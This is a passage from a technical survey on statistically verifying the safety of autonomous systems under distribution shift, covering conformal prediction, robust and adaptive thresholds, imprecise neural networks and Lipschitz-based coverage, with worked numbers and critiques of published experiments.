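It has the same form as the confidence bound on a failure rate, with confidence $1-\beta$. If the tester uses the highest score as $\bar C$, the miss rate exceeds $\delta$ with probability $(1-\delta)^K$. For $\delta = 0.1\%$ and 95% confidence, this requires 2,995 runs, the same number of tests without a failure needed to bound a failure rate at 0.1%. The marginal version needs only 999 runs because its guarantee is weaker.

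The exact calculation uses the beta distribution, which describes how a threshold's coverage varies between calibrations. Simpler formulas need far more data for such a small $\delta$. The survey gives one that raises the quantile level from $1-\delta$ to $1-\delta+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2K)}$, which here produces a finite threshold only after about 1.5 million runs. A second formula, designed for small $\delta$, needs about 17,000 runs.

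With the same evidence, a tester can either fix what counts as a failure and estimate its probability, as in a failure-rate bound, or fix the probability and find the matching score, as in conformal prediction. Conformal prediction is useful to a tester who wants to know how close the car comes to hitting someone, but it adds nothing for a tester who only wants to know whether the car hits anyone.

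### Scores for requirements over time

Safety requirements for controllers often concern a whole run, such as "the aircraft stays above 60 feet for the next 105 seconds". Engineers write them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how quantities change over time. A run's robustness is the margin by which it meets a requirement. For the altitude requirement, this is the lowest altitude in the run minus 60 feet. If a run has to meet two requirements, its robustness is the smaller of the two margins. If it has to reach a goal at some point, its robustness is the largest margin it achieves at any moment. A negative value means that the run violates the requirement, so the negative of the robustness can serve as a conformal score.

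*Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference* (Fan, Qin and colleagues, 2020) uses robustness values to map where a controller is safe. The method draws parameters, such as a car's starting position and speed, from a user-supplied distribution and simulates a run for each draw. It trains a surrogate model on half of the runs to predict robustness from the parameters, and uses the other half to compute a conformal limit $d$ on the prediction error. It then labels a region of parameters safe if the lowest prediction there is above $d$, labels it unsafe if the highest is below $-d$, and otherwise splits it into smaller regions.

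Fan and colleagues classified nearly all of the parameter space in eleven case studies at a 95% level. For an underpowered car that has to climb a hill, the method labelled 88.7% of starting conditions safe and 11.3% unsafe, close to the result of dense uniform sampling. A lane-keeping controller settled quickly enough in 77.2% of the space and too slowly in 22.0%, with 0.8% undecided. The match with sampling was poorer for an F-16's ground-collision avoidance, where the method labelled 96% of the space unsafe. They attribute this to an irregular boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, which makes the intervals wide.

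The method also missed some unsafe conditions in a simulation of diabetes treatment with five meals a day. It labelled the whole space safe, although sampling showed that 6.6% was unsafe. Fan and colleagues report ten simulations per region for this case. If half were used for calibration, as the algorithm prescribes, each region had five calibration runs, but a finite threshold at 95% requires at least 19. Below this minimum, the only valid interval is infinitely wide, although they write that their approach can provide the required guarantee with any number of samples.

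The marginal guarantee limits the probability that a region is labeled "safe" and a new run in it then fails, but not the failure rate among regions selected for having that label. For example, in pass-or-fail testing, a system that fails 0.2% of the time has a 13.5% chance of passing 999 runs in a row, and it still fails 0.2% of the time afterward.

### Weighted calibration data

When only the mix of inputs changes, the tester can reweight the calibration scores. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method in 2019. It uses the density ratio $w(x)$ from importance weighting. Given all $K+1$ runs without their order, the probability that a particular one is the deployment run is proportional to its density ratio. The ranks are no longer equally likely, but their probabilities are known. The threshold for a new input $x_0$ is the smallest $c$ for which

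$$\sum_{i:\,R_i \le c} w(x_i) \ \ge\ (1-\delta)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{K} w(x_i) + w(x_0)\Big).$$

If all ratios equal 1, this is the ordinary threshold.

In the earlier example, snow becomes five times as common, rising from 10% of scenes to 50%. For $\delta = 0.1\%$, a finite threshold then requires about 555 runs if the next scene is clear and about 4,995 if it has snow. The snow requirement is five times the 999 runs needed without the shift, and the same shift also multiplies a failure-rate bound by five.

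Weighting restores the full guarantee without a worst-case margin if the ratios are correct. Cauchois and colleagues argue that these ratios are hard to obtain when inputs have many features. They also doubt that real shifts usually leave the relation between inputs and outcomes unchanged, since important causes may be missing from the data. For instance, a change from light to heavy snow doesn't appear in records that list only "snow".

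Ai and Ren proposed a method in 2024 that treats shifts in recorded inputs separately from shifts in outcomes given those inputs. It corrects for the input shift by reweighting the calibration data, with weights that a tester can estimate from deployment inputs without outcomes. For the outcome shift, it takes the worst case over a family of distributions, so it assumes the worst only where the change is unknown. For example, known weights for weather could correct for more snow, while a small family of distributions allows for changes in the kind of snow.

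### Worst-case thresholds

A tester who knows only that the deployment distribution is close to the test distribution can raise the threshold enough to maintain coverage for every distribution that close. The simplest case uses total variation distance. If the test distribution $P$ and the deployment distribution $Q$ are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, an ordinary threshold with coverage $1-\delta$ under $P$ has coverage of at least $1-\delta-\varepsilon$ under $Q$, just as a failure rate can rise by at most $\varepsilon$. To keep coverage of at least $1-\delta$ under $Q$, the tester calibrates for a miss probability of $\delta-\varepsilon$ under $P$.

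This quickly requires many more runs when $\delta$ is small. For a target of 0.1%, a radius of 0.05% raises the minimum number of runs from 999 to 1,999, and a radius of 0.09% raises it to 9,999. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.1%, the only valid threshold is infinite, because the family then includes distributions in which one run in a thousand has an arbitrarily bad score.

Cauchois and colleagues solve the problem for f-divergences that exclude inputs with no probability under $P$, such as the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences. Let $g(\beta)$ be the lowest coverage, over all distributions in the family, of a threshold that has coverage $\beta$ under $P$. If a score above the threshold counts as a failure, a test failure rate of $1-\beta$ corresponds to a worst-case failure rate of $1-g(\beta)$, so the earlier formulas apply. The tester finds the $\beta$ for which $g(\beta) = 1-\delta$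 and sets the threshold at the $\beta$-quantile of the calibration scores, with a small correction for the finite sample. This $\beta$ depends on the divergence, the radius $r$ and $\delta$, but not on $P$ or the system. For $\delta = 0.1\%$ and a radius of 0.01, the tester needs about 12,000 runs to get a finite threshold with the chi-squared divergence and about 60 million with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

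The family only has to contain the deployment distribution of the scores. Two input distributions are always at least as far apart as the score distributions they produce, so a limit on the input shift also limits the score shift. A limit on the score shift does not limit the input shift, so even a small family can cover some large input shifts. For example, if deployment changes only the colour of the cars and the controller ignores colour, the inputs shift but the scores do not.

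Cauchois and colleagues prove a lower bound on coverage that holds for any true shift and declines gradually as the shift exceeds the chosen radius. When the shift is measured in total variation, coverage falls short of the target by at most the excess. For example, if a tester allowed for a shift of 0.05% and the true shift is 0.15%, the miss rate for a 0.1% target is at most 0.2%. Cauchois and colleagues also suggest a way to choose the radius from groups of calibration inputs with unusually high scores, but they call it heuristic.

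### Small changes to every run

Total variation is a poor measure of shift when deployment changes every run slightly. Suppose worn brakes reduce every gap by 10 cm. If the test gaps vary little, the two score distributions may hardly overlap, putting their total variation distance close to 1. Yet loosening the threshold by 10 cm would be enough to account for the change.

Aolaritei and colleagues (2025) base a conformal method on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows for both kinds of change. Within its two radii, $\eta$ and $\rho$, every score may move by up to $\eta$, and a share $\rho$ of the runs may also change to any score. In the worst case, both changes reach their limits, so the tester takes the calibration score at level $1-\delta+\rho$ and adds $\eta$.

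With $\delta = 0.1\%$, $\rho = 0.05\%$ and $\eta = 0.2$ m, the tester needs at least 1,999 runs. If the closest approach in those runs was 0.9 m, the limit for deployment is 0.7 m. The local allowance $\eta$ accounts for the difference and requires no extra runs. As before, the threshold becomes infinite when the other allowance, $\rho$, reaches $\delta$.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

Adaptive conformal prediction makes no assumption about the deployment distribution, which may change at every step. Instead, it adjusts the threshold after each run. At step $t$ the threshold is the $1-\delta_t$ quantile of the past scores. Let $e_t$ be 1 if the new score exceeds it and 0 otherwise. A common rule is

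$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size. After a miss, $\delta_t$ falls and the threshold becomes more cautious. After each run without a miss, it relaxes slightly.

Adding up this rule over $T$ runs gives the long-run guarantee:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t = \delta + \frac{\delta_1 - \delta_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The values of $\delta_t$ stay between about 0 and 1, because an infinite threshold rules out further misses and an extremely low one makes a miss certain. The last term therefore shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the inputs are. With $\gamma = 0.01$, it takes about 100,000 runs to guarantee that the average miss rate is within 0.1 percentage points of its target.

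This guarantee is of little use for deciding whether to release a system. The threshold adapts only after misses in use, and for a self-driving car a miss could be a collision. The guarantee also covers only an average, so it permits many misses in one week if there are few in the others. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, reject adaptive methods for planning a vehicle's path because an average over time does not ensure safety at each point. Such methods are better suited to forecasts that people can check often and whose errors do little harm.

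### Experiments with aircraft, robots and drones

Researchers have tested worst-case thresholds mostly in runtime verification, where a monitor predicts during a run whether the rest of it will meet a requirement. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, used a neural network to predict the rest of the run. The score is the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness. The monitor subtracts the threshold from the predicted robustness of each new run, and if the result is positive, the run will meet the requirement with probability at least $1-\delta$.

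Zhao and colleagues' first example used the altitude of a simulated F-16, adding random noise to every reading with a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in deployment. The monitor used the run up to step 100 to predict the next five steps. They set $\delta$ to 20% and repeated the experiment 50 times, each time with 2,000 calibration runs and 100 test runs. Ordinary conformal prediction fell short of 80% coverage, whereas the robust threshold reached it.

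A second example used a simulated robot arm that picks up a box, shows it to a human inspector and puts it down. The box must move slowly when it is near the inspector. In deployment, the range of starting positions shifted by 1 cm in each of two directions, so about 10% of the deployment positions could not occur in calibration. The monitor predicted the last 516 steps of the task. Zhao and colleagues used only runs in which the arm completed the task, so the guarantee does not cover failed grasps.

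*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to swarms of five, seven and ten drones flying among 14 obstacles. One drone had to avoid the obstacles, reach a goal and keep in contact with an observer through the other drones. The drones' reference speed dropped from 6 to 5.9 in deployment. In 50 repetitions of 100 test runs each, coverage for the five-drone swarm again fell below 80% with the ordinary threshold but not with the robust one.

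In all these experiments $\delta$ was 20%, so the ordinary threshold would use the 80th percentile of the calibration scores. The table gives the estimated shift, measured in total variation, and the percentile that the robust threshold used, before the small correction for sample size.

| System | Calibration runs | Estimated shift | Percentile used |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 altitude | 2,000 | 0.142 | 94.2 |
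| Robot arm | 1,500 | 0.051 | 85.1 |
| One drone in a swarm of five | 500 | 0.172 | 97.2 |
| Swarm of five | 500 | 0.140 | 94.0 |
| Swarm of seven | 500 | 0.077 | 87.7 |
| Swarm of ten | 500 | 0.145 | 94.5 |

These changes are physically small, with the drones flying less than 2% slower, but the estimated shift in the scores was as high as 0.172. For a target miss probability of 0.1%, even the smallest shift in the table is 51 times the target, so all of these thresholds would be infinite.

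Measuring the shift in the scores rather than in whole runs made the F-16 example possible. The noise changed in all 106 altitude readings, so the distributions of whole runs are at least 0.46 apart in total variation. With $\delta$ at 20%, a radius that large would leave no finite threshold. But estimating the shift in the scores took 1,000 runs from the deployment distribution, and a tester with that many runs could calibrate on them directly without assuming anything about the shift. Both papers use the estimate only to check the method, and suggest that engineers treat the radius as a safety margin to tune.

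The monitors described so far score the requirement as a whole and do not show which part of it is at risk. Both papers also describe interpretable versions, which compute a limit for each condition at each future time. These are more cautious, and most of them reached 80% coverage even without the correction for shift. They can also be slower. For ten drones, one of them took 7.8 seconds to check a run, compared with 0.09 seconds for the direct method. Calibrating the direct method took 47 seconds, but the tester does this only once, before the system is in use.

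The quality of the predictor affects how useful the limits are. In a single trial with five drones, a coverage target of 70% and a radius of 0.217, a recurrent network achieved 78%, a convolutional network 69% and a transformer 87%. With 100 test runs, the standard error is nearly five percentage points, so 69% is consistent with the target. The transformer made the largest errors and therefore had the most cautious limits, which gave little information about the actual margin of individual runs.

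### Synthetic calibration data

Rahaman and colleagues tried to reduce the shift by generating calibration data for the current conditions. They assume the environment depends on a quantity the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. A diffusion model, a type of generative neural network, learns how the distribution of prediction errors changes with this quantity. During operation, the vehicle measures the quantity, generates synthetic scores and computes a threshold from them. A robust correction then only has to cover the difference between the synthetic and real scores.

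The experiment simulated a vehicle in a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. Rahaman and colleagues created ten environments, each with more sideways movement by the agents than the last. They trained the diffusion model on five of them and kept the other five for testing. Four of the test environments lay between two training environments, so the test mostly measured interpolation. The observed quantity was the agents' average sideways speed, and the target coverage was 90%.

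One experiment compared four planners. The first used a threshold from a single fixed calibration set and often violated the safety distance when it planned the whole route in advance. The second used synthetic scores without a correction, which also led to violations. The other two added a correction, with a radius either estimated from test data or calculated from the diffusion model's error. Both kept coverage at 90% or more and almost always stayed safe. When the vehicle replanned at every step, even the planners with poor coverage had fewer collisions, because they could react to what the agents did. A low collision rate is therefore weak evidence that the thresholds are valid.

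Planning took about 42 milliseconds per step without synthetic data and up to half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic scores. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulation advanced in steps of an eighth of a second, so a vehicle that replanned at every step would need a faster generator. Generating more scores would not make the guarantee independent of real data, because both corrections rely on errors measured in the test environments, or in the most similar known ones if the current conditions are new.

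## Learning the family of distributions from the tests

With the worst-case methods above, the tester has to choose a family of distributions before computing a bound. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*, describe a procedure that produces the bound and the family together. It runs a black-box system from many initial states and returns a performance threshold $t$ and a set of distributions over initial states. For every distribution $Q$ in that set, the claim is

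$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}\big(\text{score}(x) \ge t\big) \ge 1-\frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

Higher scores are better. For the driving controller, the score could be the smallest gap to a pedestrian during a run, and a run fails if that gap is below $t$. The tester chooses $\lambda$. Dutta and his co-authors call it a confidence parameter, but $1/\lambda$ is a limit on the failure rate, so $\lambda = 20$ means that at least 95% of runs pass. The claim does not include a separate probability that the tests were unrepresentative.

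### The algorithm

The procedure trains several ordinary neural networks to predict the score from the initial state. Dutta and colleagues call this group an imprecise neural network. For a state $x$, its upper bound $u(x)$ is the highest prediction and its lower bound $l(x)$ is the lowest. The gap between the bounds serves as a measure of uncertainty, because the networks start from different random weights and their predictions tend to differ where there is no training data.

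1. Draw initial states from the whole space, run the system from each, and train the networks on the scores.
2. Find the state where $u(x)-l(x)$ is largest. A verification tool called Sherlock does this by combining integer programming with a gradient-guided search.
3. Draw more states uniformly from a small box around that state, run the system from them, and retrain the networks on all the data.
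4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Use Sherlock to find the lowest value of $l(x)$ over all explored regions, and subtract a margin $\lambda\beta$. The result is $t$.

The number $\beta$ is a setting of the training loss. Earlier methods often chose their tests using Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that attach an uncertainty to each prediction. Gaussian processes scale poorly beyond about ten dimensions.

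Sherlock analyses only the networks, so the system remains a black box. Its search can prove that no state in a region has a lower *predicted* score, but the system may still do worse than predicted. Suppose the driving controller fails in a corner that fills 0.1% of the space. The first 200 uniform draws have an 82% chance of missing this corner. If all the networks then predict good scores there, they don't disagree, and nothing directs further tests to the corner.

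### Contamination families and credal sets

The explored regions are the whole space and the boxes added in step 3. Let $U_j$ be the uniform distribution over region $j$. Mixing these with weights $\gamma_j$ that add up to 1 gives a central distribution $\tilde P = \sum_j \gamma_j U_j$. The family consists of all distributions of the form

$$(1-\alpha)\tilde P + \alpha R, \qquad R \text{ any distribution}.$$

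Here $\alpha$ is the share of deployment inputs that can follow any distribution, even one concentrated on a single state. The remaining share, $1-\alpha$, follows the central distribution. In the earlier confidence bounds, $\alpha$ was an error probability.

Statisticians call this a contamination family, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964. It is a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions that represents uncertainty about which one is correct. Convex means that a mixture of any two members is also a member. Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues propagate bounds on input probabilities through a network, and those bounds describe another credal set.

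When there are finitely many inputs, every member of a contamination family is a mixture of distributions that each put the whole share $\alpha$ on one input, as *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) explains. The worst case therefore puts it on the input most likely to fail:

$$\sup_Q p_Q = (1-\alpha)\,p_{\tilde P} + \alpha \max_x \Pr(\text{failure on } x).$$

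In *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026) prove the same formula for general losses and use it to connect credal sets with distributionally robust optimisation. They also compare adding inputs with removing them. If the failure rate under $\tilde P$ is 0.1%, adding inputs that always fail until they make up 1% of the total raises the rate to 1.099%, while removing 1% of the inputs, all safe, raises it only to 0.101%. A total variation family of radius 0.01 allows both changes, which together give the 1.1% calculated earlier.

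The formula also shows how much any method can guarantee. Suppose the system is deterministic and the claim is a failure rate of at most 5%. If $\alpha$ is above 5%, a single failing input anywhere in the space makes the claim false, and black-box tests cannot rule out such an input.

For smaller $\alpha$, ordinary sampling is enough. With $\alpha = 4\%$, a tester can draw 287 fresh inputs from $\tilde P$ and use the lowest score as the threshold. With 95% confidence, at most 1.04% of runs under $\tilde P$ score below it, so at most 5% do under any distribution in the family. The guarantee requires the neural networks only when $\alpha$ is larger, and then they have to rule out failures on untested inputs. Dutta and his co-authors allow any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 but don't give its value in their experimental settings.

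### The theorem and the idea of its proof

The central theorem is that the interval from $l(x)-\lambda\beta$ to $u(x)+\lambda\beta$ contains the score with probability at least $1-1/\lambda$, for every distribution in the family. The performance threshold $t$ follows from this because $t$ is at most the lower end of the interval at every explored state.

The argument comes from Oala, Heiss and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Neural Networks*, who wanted error bars for medical image reconstruction. They used one network whose weights are intervals instead of a group of networks. For a single distribution and a score $y$, their training loss is

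$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max(y-u(x),0)^2 + \max(l(x)-y,0)^2 + \beta\big(u(x)-l(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first two terms penalise scores outside the bounds, and the third penalises wide intervals.

Suppose training has reached the exact minimum, and consider raising $u$ by a tiny constant everywhere. The first term falls at a rate of twice the mean excess, $2\,\mathbb{E}[\max(y-u(x),0)]$, and the third grows at a rate of $\beta$. At the minimum these rates must balance, so the mean excess above $u$ is exactly $\beta/2$. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity reaches a level $c$ with probability at most its mean divided by $c$. The probability that the score exceeds $u(x)$ by $\lambda\beta$ or more is therefore at most

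$$\frac{\beta/2}{\lambda\beta} = \frac{1}{2\lambda}.$$

The same reasoning applies below $l(x)$, and the two sides add up to $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 20$, each side contributes 2.5%, so a tester who only cares about low scores would get 97.5% rather than 95%.

Oala and colleagues state that this bound holds only for the distribution of the training data. Without the extra margin, their intervals contained 89% of the true values in an artificial task and 76% in CT scans of a patient they had left out of the training data.

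Dutta and colleagues cover a whole family of distributions by replacing the averages in the loss with worst-case averages over the family. They then repeat the argument with the largest mean excess that any distribution in the family produces.

### Where the proof falls short

The proof assumes that training exactly minimises the worst-case loss over the true distributions. In practice, training uses a few thousand runs and may not reach an exact minimum even on those. Networks can also fit their training data more closely than new data, in which case the mean excess on new inputs is above $\beta/2$. A confidence bound would have to allow for this, but the theorem does not include the sample size.

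The argument requires raising $u$ without changing $l$. Oala and colleagues' network allows this because it has separate parameters for the two bounds, but a group of networks may not. The network with the highest prediction at one state may have the lowest at another, and raising its output then moves both bounds. Even a perfectly trained group may therefore not have a mean excess of $\beta/2$.

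The step from one distribution to a family also contains an error. At the minimum, the balance of rates determines the mean excess under a distribution that maximises the loss. The proof assumes this is the largest mean excess in the family, but the loss depends on squared excesses, so another distribution in the family can have a larger mean excess.

A small example, which is not in the paper, shows the difference. Suppose there are two initial states, one that always scores 0 and one that always scores 1. The family contains every mixture of them, and the bounds $l$ and $u$ must be the same for both states. For bounds between 0 and 1, the worst-case loss is

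$$\max\big(l^2,\,(1-u)^2\big) + \beta(u-l).$$

For $\beta$ below one half, this is smallest at $l=\beta$ and $u=1-\beta$, so each bound lies $\beta$ inside the range of outcomes. An even mixture of the two states is one of the distributions that maximise the loss, and its mean excess above $u$ is $\beta/2$, as the proof requires. But the distribution that always picks the second state has a mean excess of $\beta$.

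This invalidates the step but doesn't refute the theorem's conclusion, because both scores are only $\beta$ outside the bounds, well within the margin of $\lambda\beta$.

The conclusion can also fail if a rare disaster dominates the loss. Let state A make up 99.9% of the central distribution and state B the other 0.1%, with $\alpha = 10\%$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 20$. State A scores 1, except in one run in a million, where it scores −499. State B always scores 0. The bounds are again the same for both states.

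The disaster alone gives A a mean squared error of about 0.25 for any $l$ between 0 and 1. Raising $l$ above 0 narrows the interval, and the worst-case loss keeps falling until B's squared error, $l^2$, also reaches about 0.25, so the minimum is at $l \approx 0.5$. Subtracting the margin of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.3, which B never reaches. If all the contamination falls on B, B makes up 10.1% of deployment, so the failure rate is 10.1% instead of the guaranteed 5%.

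In both examples, the bounds must be equal at every state. If the networks were flexible enough to reach the minimum at each state separately, the argument for a single distribution would apply state by state, and the conclusion would hold for every mixture. But that would require a guarantee for each input separately, and finite data cannot provide one without further assumptions, as with conformal prediction.

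### Experiments on ten simulated robots

Dutta and his co-authors tested the procedure on ten standard control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The tasks range from balancing a pendulum, with 4 input dimensions, to controlling a humanoid robot, with 47. The score was the average reward per time step. They used three small networks and 4,200 runs in total, with 200 at the start and 200 in each of 20 rounds of exploration. Each box was half as wide as the full range of initial states. They set $\lambda$ to 20 and tried three values of $\beta$.

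To check the thresholds, they ran each system from 20,000 initial states drawn uniformly from the whole space. In every task and for every $\beta$, more than 99% of the scores were above the threshold, against a target of 95%. This check alone is strong evidence about uniform inputs, since even the lowest result, 99.1%, supports a 95% confidence upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. High coverage is also easy to achieve when the threshold is below the lowest prediction anywhere in the space, because most states score well above it.

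The same check limits the family of distributions for which the guarantee can hold. In six of the ten tasks, some runs fell below the threshold for at least one value of $\beta$. If runs from the same initial state always end the same way, a contaminating distribution can consist entirely of the initial states of those runs, which makes the failure rate at least $\alpha$. In that case, the 95% guarantee is false at these thresholds for every $\alpha$ above 5%.

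Dutta and colleagues also compared their intervals with conformal prediction. The "shifted" test used states drawn uniformly from the whole space, whereas the training and calibration data came mostly from the boxes. In the slides for their 2025 conference talk, they add robust conformal prediction to the comparison. The table gives coverage and interval width for $\beta = 0.001$, using the more conservative of the two robust versions.

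| Task (input dimensions) | Conformal | Robust conformal | Imprecise network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (47) | 98%, 2.7 | 99%, 3.5 | 99%, 2.8 |
| Humanoid standing up (47) | 95%, 143 | 99%, 297 | 99%, 305 |
| Ant (29) | 94%, 3.2 | 98%, 4.8 | 100%, 4.3 |
| Half-Cheetah (18) | 93%, 0.49 | 98%, 0.65 | 100%, 1.9 |
| Walker (18) | 94%, 5.2 | 99%, 7.1 | 99%, 5.2 |
| Hopper (12) | 97%, 2.9 | 99%, 3.3 | 100%, 2.5 |
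| Swimmer (10) | 92%, 0.0028 | 98%, 0.0090 | 100%, 0.050 |
| Reacher (8) | 91%, 0.033 | 99%, 0.042 | 100%, 0.085 |
| Double pendulum (6) | 94%, 0.0067 | 99%, 0.0088 | 100%, 0.051 |
| Pendulum (4) | 100%, 0.0012 | 99%, 0.0012 | 100%, 0.042 |

In four of the tasks with 12 or more dimensions, the imprecise network gave narrower intervals than robust conformal prediction, at similar coverage. In the small tasks its intervals were much wider, up to 35 times as wide for the pendulum. Most of that width comes from the margin $\lambda\beta$, which is added on both sides and makes every interval at least $2\times 20\times 0.001 = 0.04$ wide. Disagreement between the networks therefore accounts for only about 0.002 of the pendulum's 0.042.

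Changing $\beta$ doesn't reliably help. With $\beta = 0.01$, the margins alone are 0.4 wide, and the pendulum's interval was about 3,500 times as wide as the ordinary conformal one. With $\beta = 0.0001$, the margins nearly vanish, but the double pendulum's interval grew to 3.6, about 500 times the conformal width, probably because such a small $\beta$ hardly penalises wide intervals during training.

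The experiment provides little evidence about robustness, because the shift barely affected the scores. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged 94.8% coverage over the ten tasks on the shifted data and 94.7% on data from the training distribution. Even without a shift, coverage fell to 93% in four tasks. A result slightly below 95% in one trial therefore doesn't show that a shift has broken the guarantee.

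The shifted distribution also belongs to the family by construction. The algorithm counts the whole space as explored from the start, so a tester can put all the weight $\gamma_j$ on the whole space, which makes the uniform distribution the centre of the family. If the weights matched the actual sampling, the family would usually exclude the uniform distribution. In the ten-dimensional task, a box half as wide as the space in every dimension fills 1/1,024 of it. With 200 of the 4,200 runs in that box, $\tilde P$ is about 49 times as dense there as the uniform distribution, and the family contains the uniform distribution only if $\alpha$ is at least 98%.

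On the slides, Dutta and his co-authors list as limitations the conservative intervals, the "quite particular shape" of the family and the many settings to tune. Verification took 1.3 seconds on average for the pendulum and about two minutes for the ant. In most tasks, it took longer when the search space was larger.

### Families learned from several data sets

The boxes in Dutta and colleagues' family show where the networks disagreed, which is no evidence about where deployment inputs will fall. In *Credal Learning Theory*, Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024) instead infer a family from several data sets, each from a different source. One of their constructions fits a distribution to each data set, allows a share $\epsilon_i$ of contamination in each, and includes all mixtures of the resulting distributions.

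For safety tests, the highest failure rate in such a family is the largest value of $(1-\epsilon_i)p_i+\epsilon_i$, where $p_i$ is the failure rate for source $i$. Suppose a car passes all 3,000 tests in each of three cities, and the tester allows 1% contamination in each. With 95% joint confidence, the failure rate is at most about 1.1% for any mixture of the three cities. Caprio and colleagues assume the next distribution lies in the family, so the bound applies to a fourth city only if that city resembles a mixture of the first three, apart from the contaminated share.

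Chen and colleagues point out that the true contaminated share cannot be identified from training data alone, so they treat it as a setting and choose it by validation. In one experiment they trained a house-price model on the eastern half of California and tested it on the westernmost fifth. They chose the share by holding out blocks of the eastern region in turn, and the resulting model had a mean error 13% below that of the best competing method. This procedure assumes that differences within the east are informative about the difference between east and west.

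Contamination is also a problem when scores have no lower limit, because even a tiny share can make the worst-case average infinitely bad. Chen and colleagues use held-out data to find a region that, with a stated confidence, contains most of the training distribution. They allow arbitrary contamination inside this region and assume a limit on how extreme the losses can be outside it.

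## Assuming something about the system instead of its inputs

A tester who can't justify a limit on the deployment distribution can instead assume that the system produces similar outcomes for similar inputs. Tests at finitely many points can then prove that no input in a region fails. If they do, the failure rate is zero under every distribution on that region, so the tester only needs to know that deployment inputs stay inside it.

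### From tested points to the points between them

Let $g(x)$ be the safety margin of input $x$, which is positive if the run is safe and negative if it fails. For the driving controller, it could be the smallest gap to a pedestrian minus a required half metre. The margin is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance $d$ between inputs:

$$|g(x)-g(x')| \le L\,d(x,x').$$

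Suppose every input in the region lies within a distance $r$ of some test. For an untested input $x$ with nearest test $x_i$,

$$g(x) \ge g(x_i) - L\,d(x,x_i) \ge g(x_i) - Lr.$$

If every tested margin is above $Lr$, no input in the region fails.

For example, suppose scenes differ only in the car's speed, from 0 to 100 km/h, and the margin changes by at most 0.1 m per km/h. With ten tests at 5, 15, and so on up to 95 km/h, every speed is within 5 km/h of a tested speed, so its margin is within 0.5 m of a measured margin. If all ten measured margins are above 0.5 m, the controller is safe at every speed. This conclusion has no confidence level because it involves no random draws.

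A test with a larger margin clears a wider range of inputs. A margin of 2 m at 25 km/h clears every speed between 5 and 45 km/h, whereas a margin of 0.2 m at 85 km/h clears only 2 km/h on each side. The tester can therefore run fewer tests where the system is comfortably safe and more where it is not. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) uses unevenly spaced samples in this way to verify stability with fewer tests than an even grid would need.

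### Ten billion tests

The number of tests needed depends mainly on the number of input dimensions. Scaling every input feature to run from 0 to 1 gives a cube, which can be divided into cells of side 0.1 with one test at the centre of each. One dimension then needs 10 tests, two need 100, and ten need 10 billion. At one simulation per second, 10 billion tests take 317 years. Halving the side of the cells in ten dimensions multiplies the number of tests by 1,024.

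The required margin can also grow. If distance means the largest difference in any one feature, every input is within 0.05 of a test. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the corner of a ten-dimensional cell is 0.158 from its centre, so the margin required at each test is more than three times as large.

*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) compares Lipschitz methods with methods that use independent random samples and tolerate a small share of violations. Lipschitz methods can give non-probabilistic guarantees for deterministic systems, but usually need even more data. Samari and colleagues consider both approaches suitable mainly for simulators, where a tester can run the system many times from chosen or independently drawn states.

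Random tests can also cover a region. If cell $i$ has probability $q_i$ under the test distribution, $M$ independent tests reach every cell with probability at least $1-\sum_i(1-q_i)^M$, a bound that *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) uses for learned simulators. Reaching ten equally likely cells with 95% probability takes 51 tests, and reaching 10 billion takes about 260 billion. A random test may land at the edge of its cell, so $r$ is now the cell's full side length, 0.1. The test distribution affects only how many tests are needed to cover the region. Once the region is covered, the guarantee holds for every deployment distribution on it, and the tester can confirm coverage by checking that every cell contains a test.

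### Where the constant comes from

Tests can refute a value of $L$ but can't confirm one. Two results refute it if they differ by more than $L$ allows for the distance between their inputs, but even if no results do, the margin could drop sharply and recover between two tests. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for robots, using two systems that agree on all the data, as in the impossibility argument. If a planned movement passes through a region without data, then without restricting the untested behaviour, no deterministic method can give a finite limit on the robot's position that holds for every system that fits the data.

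Huang and colleagues' method, ForeReach, checks a fixed sequence of commands before a robot carries it out. The user supplies a simulator and a limit $L$ on how quickly the simulator's error changes between states. For a simulated car with 400 observations, ForeReach certified 98.3% of the safe plans that stayed near the data and none of the plans that left it. In a simpler system, they also tried fitting one error limit to all the observations and applying it everywhere. That method certified every plan that left the data, and half of its certificates were false.

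They then gave ForeReach a wrong constant. The true one was at least 31.7 times as large, but no pair of observations contradicted the smaller value, and ForeReach certified a plan that hit an obstacle. When they halved the constant again, the error showed up in the data in only 9 of 140 conditions.

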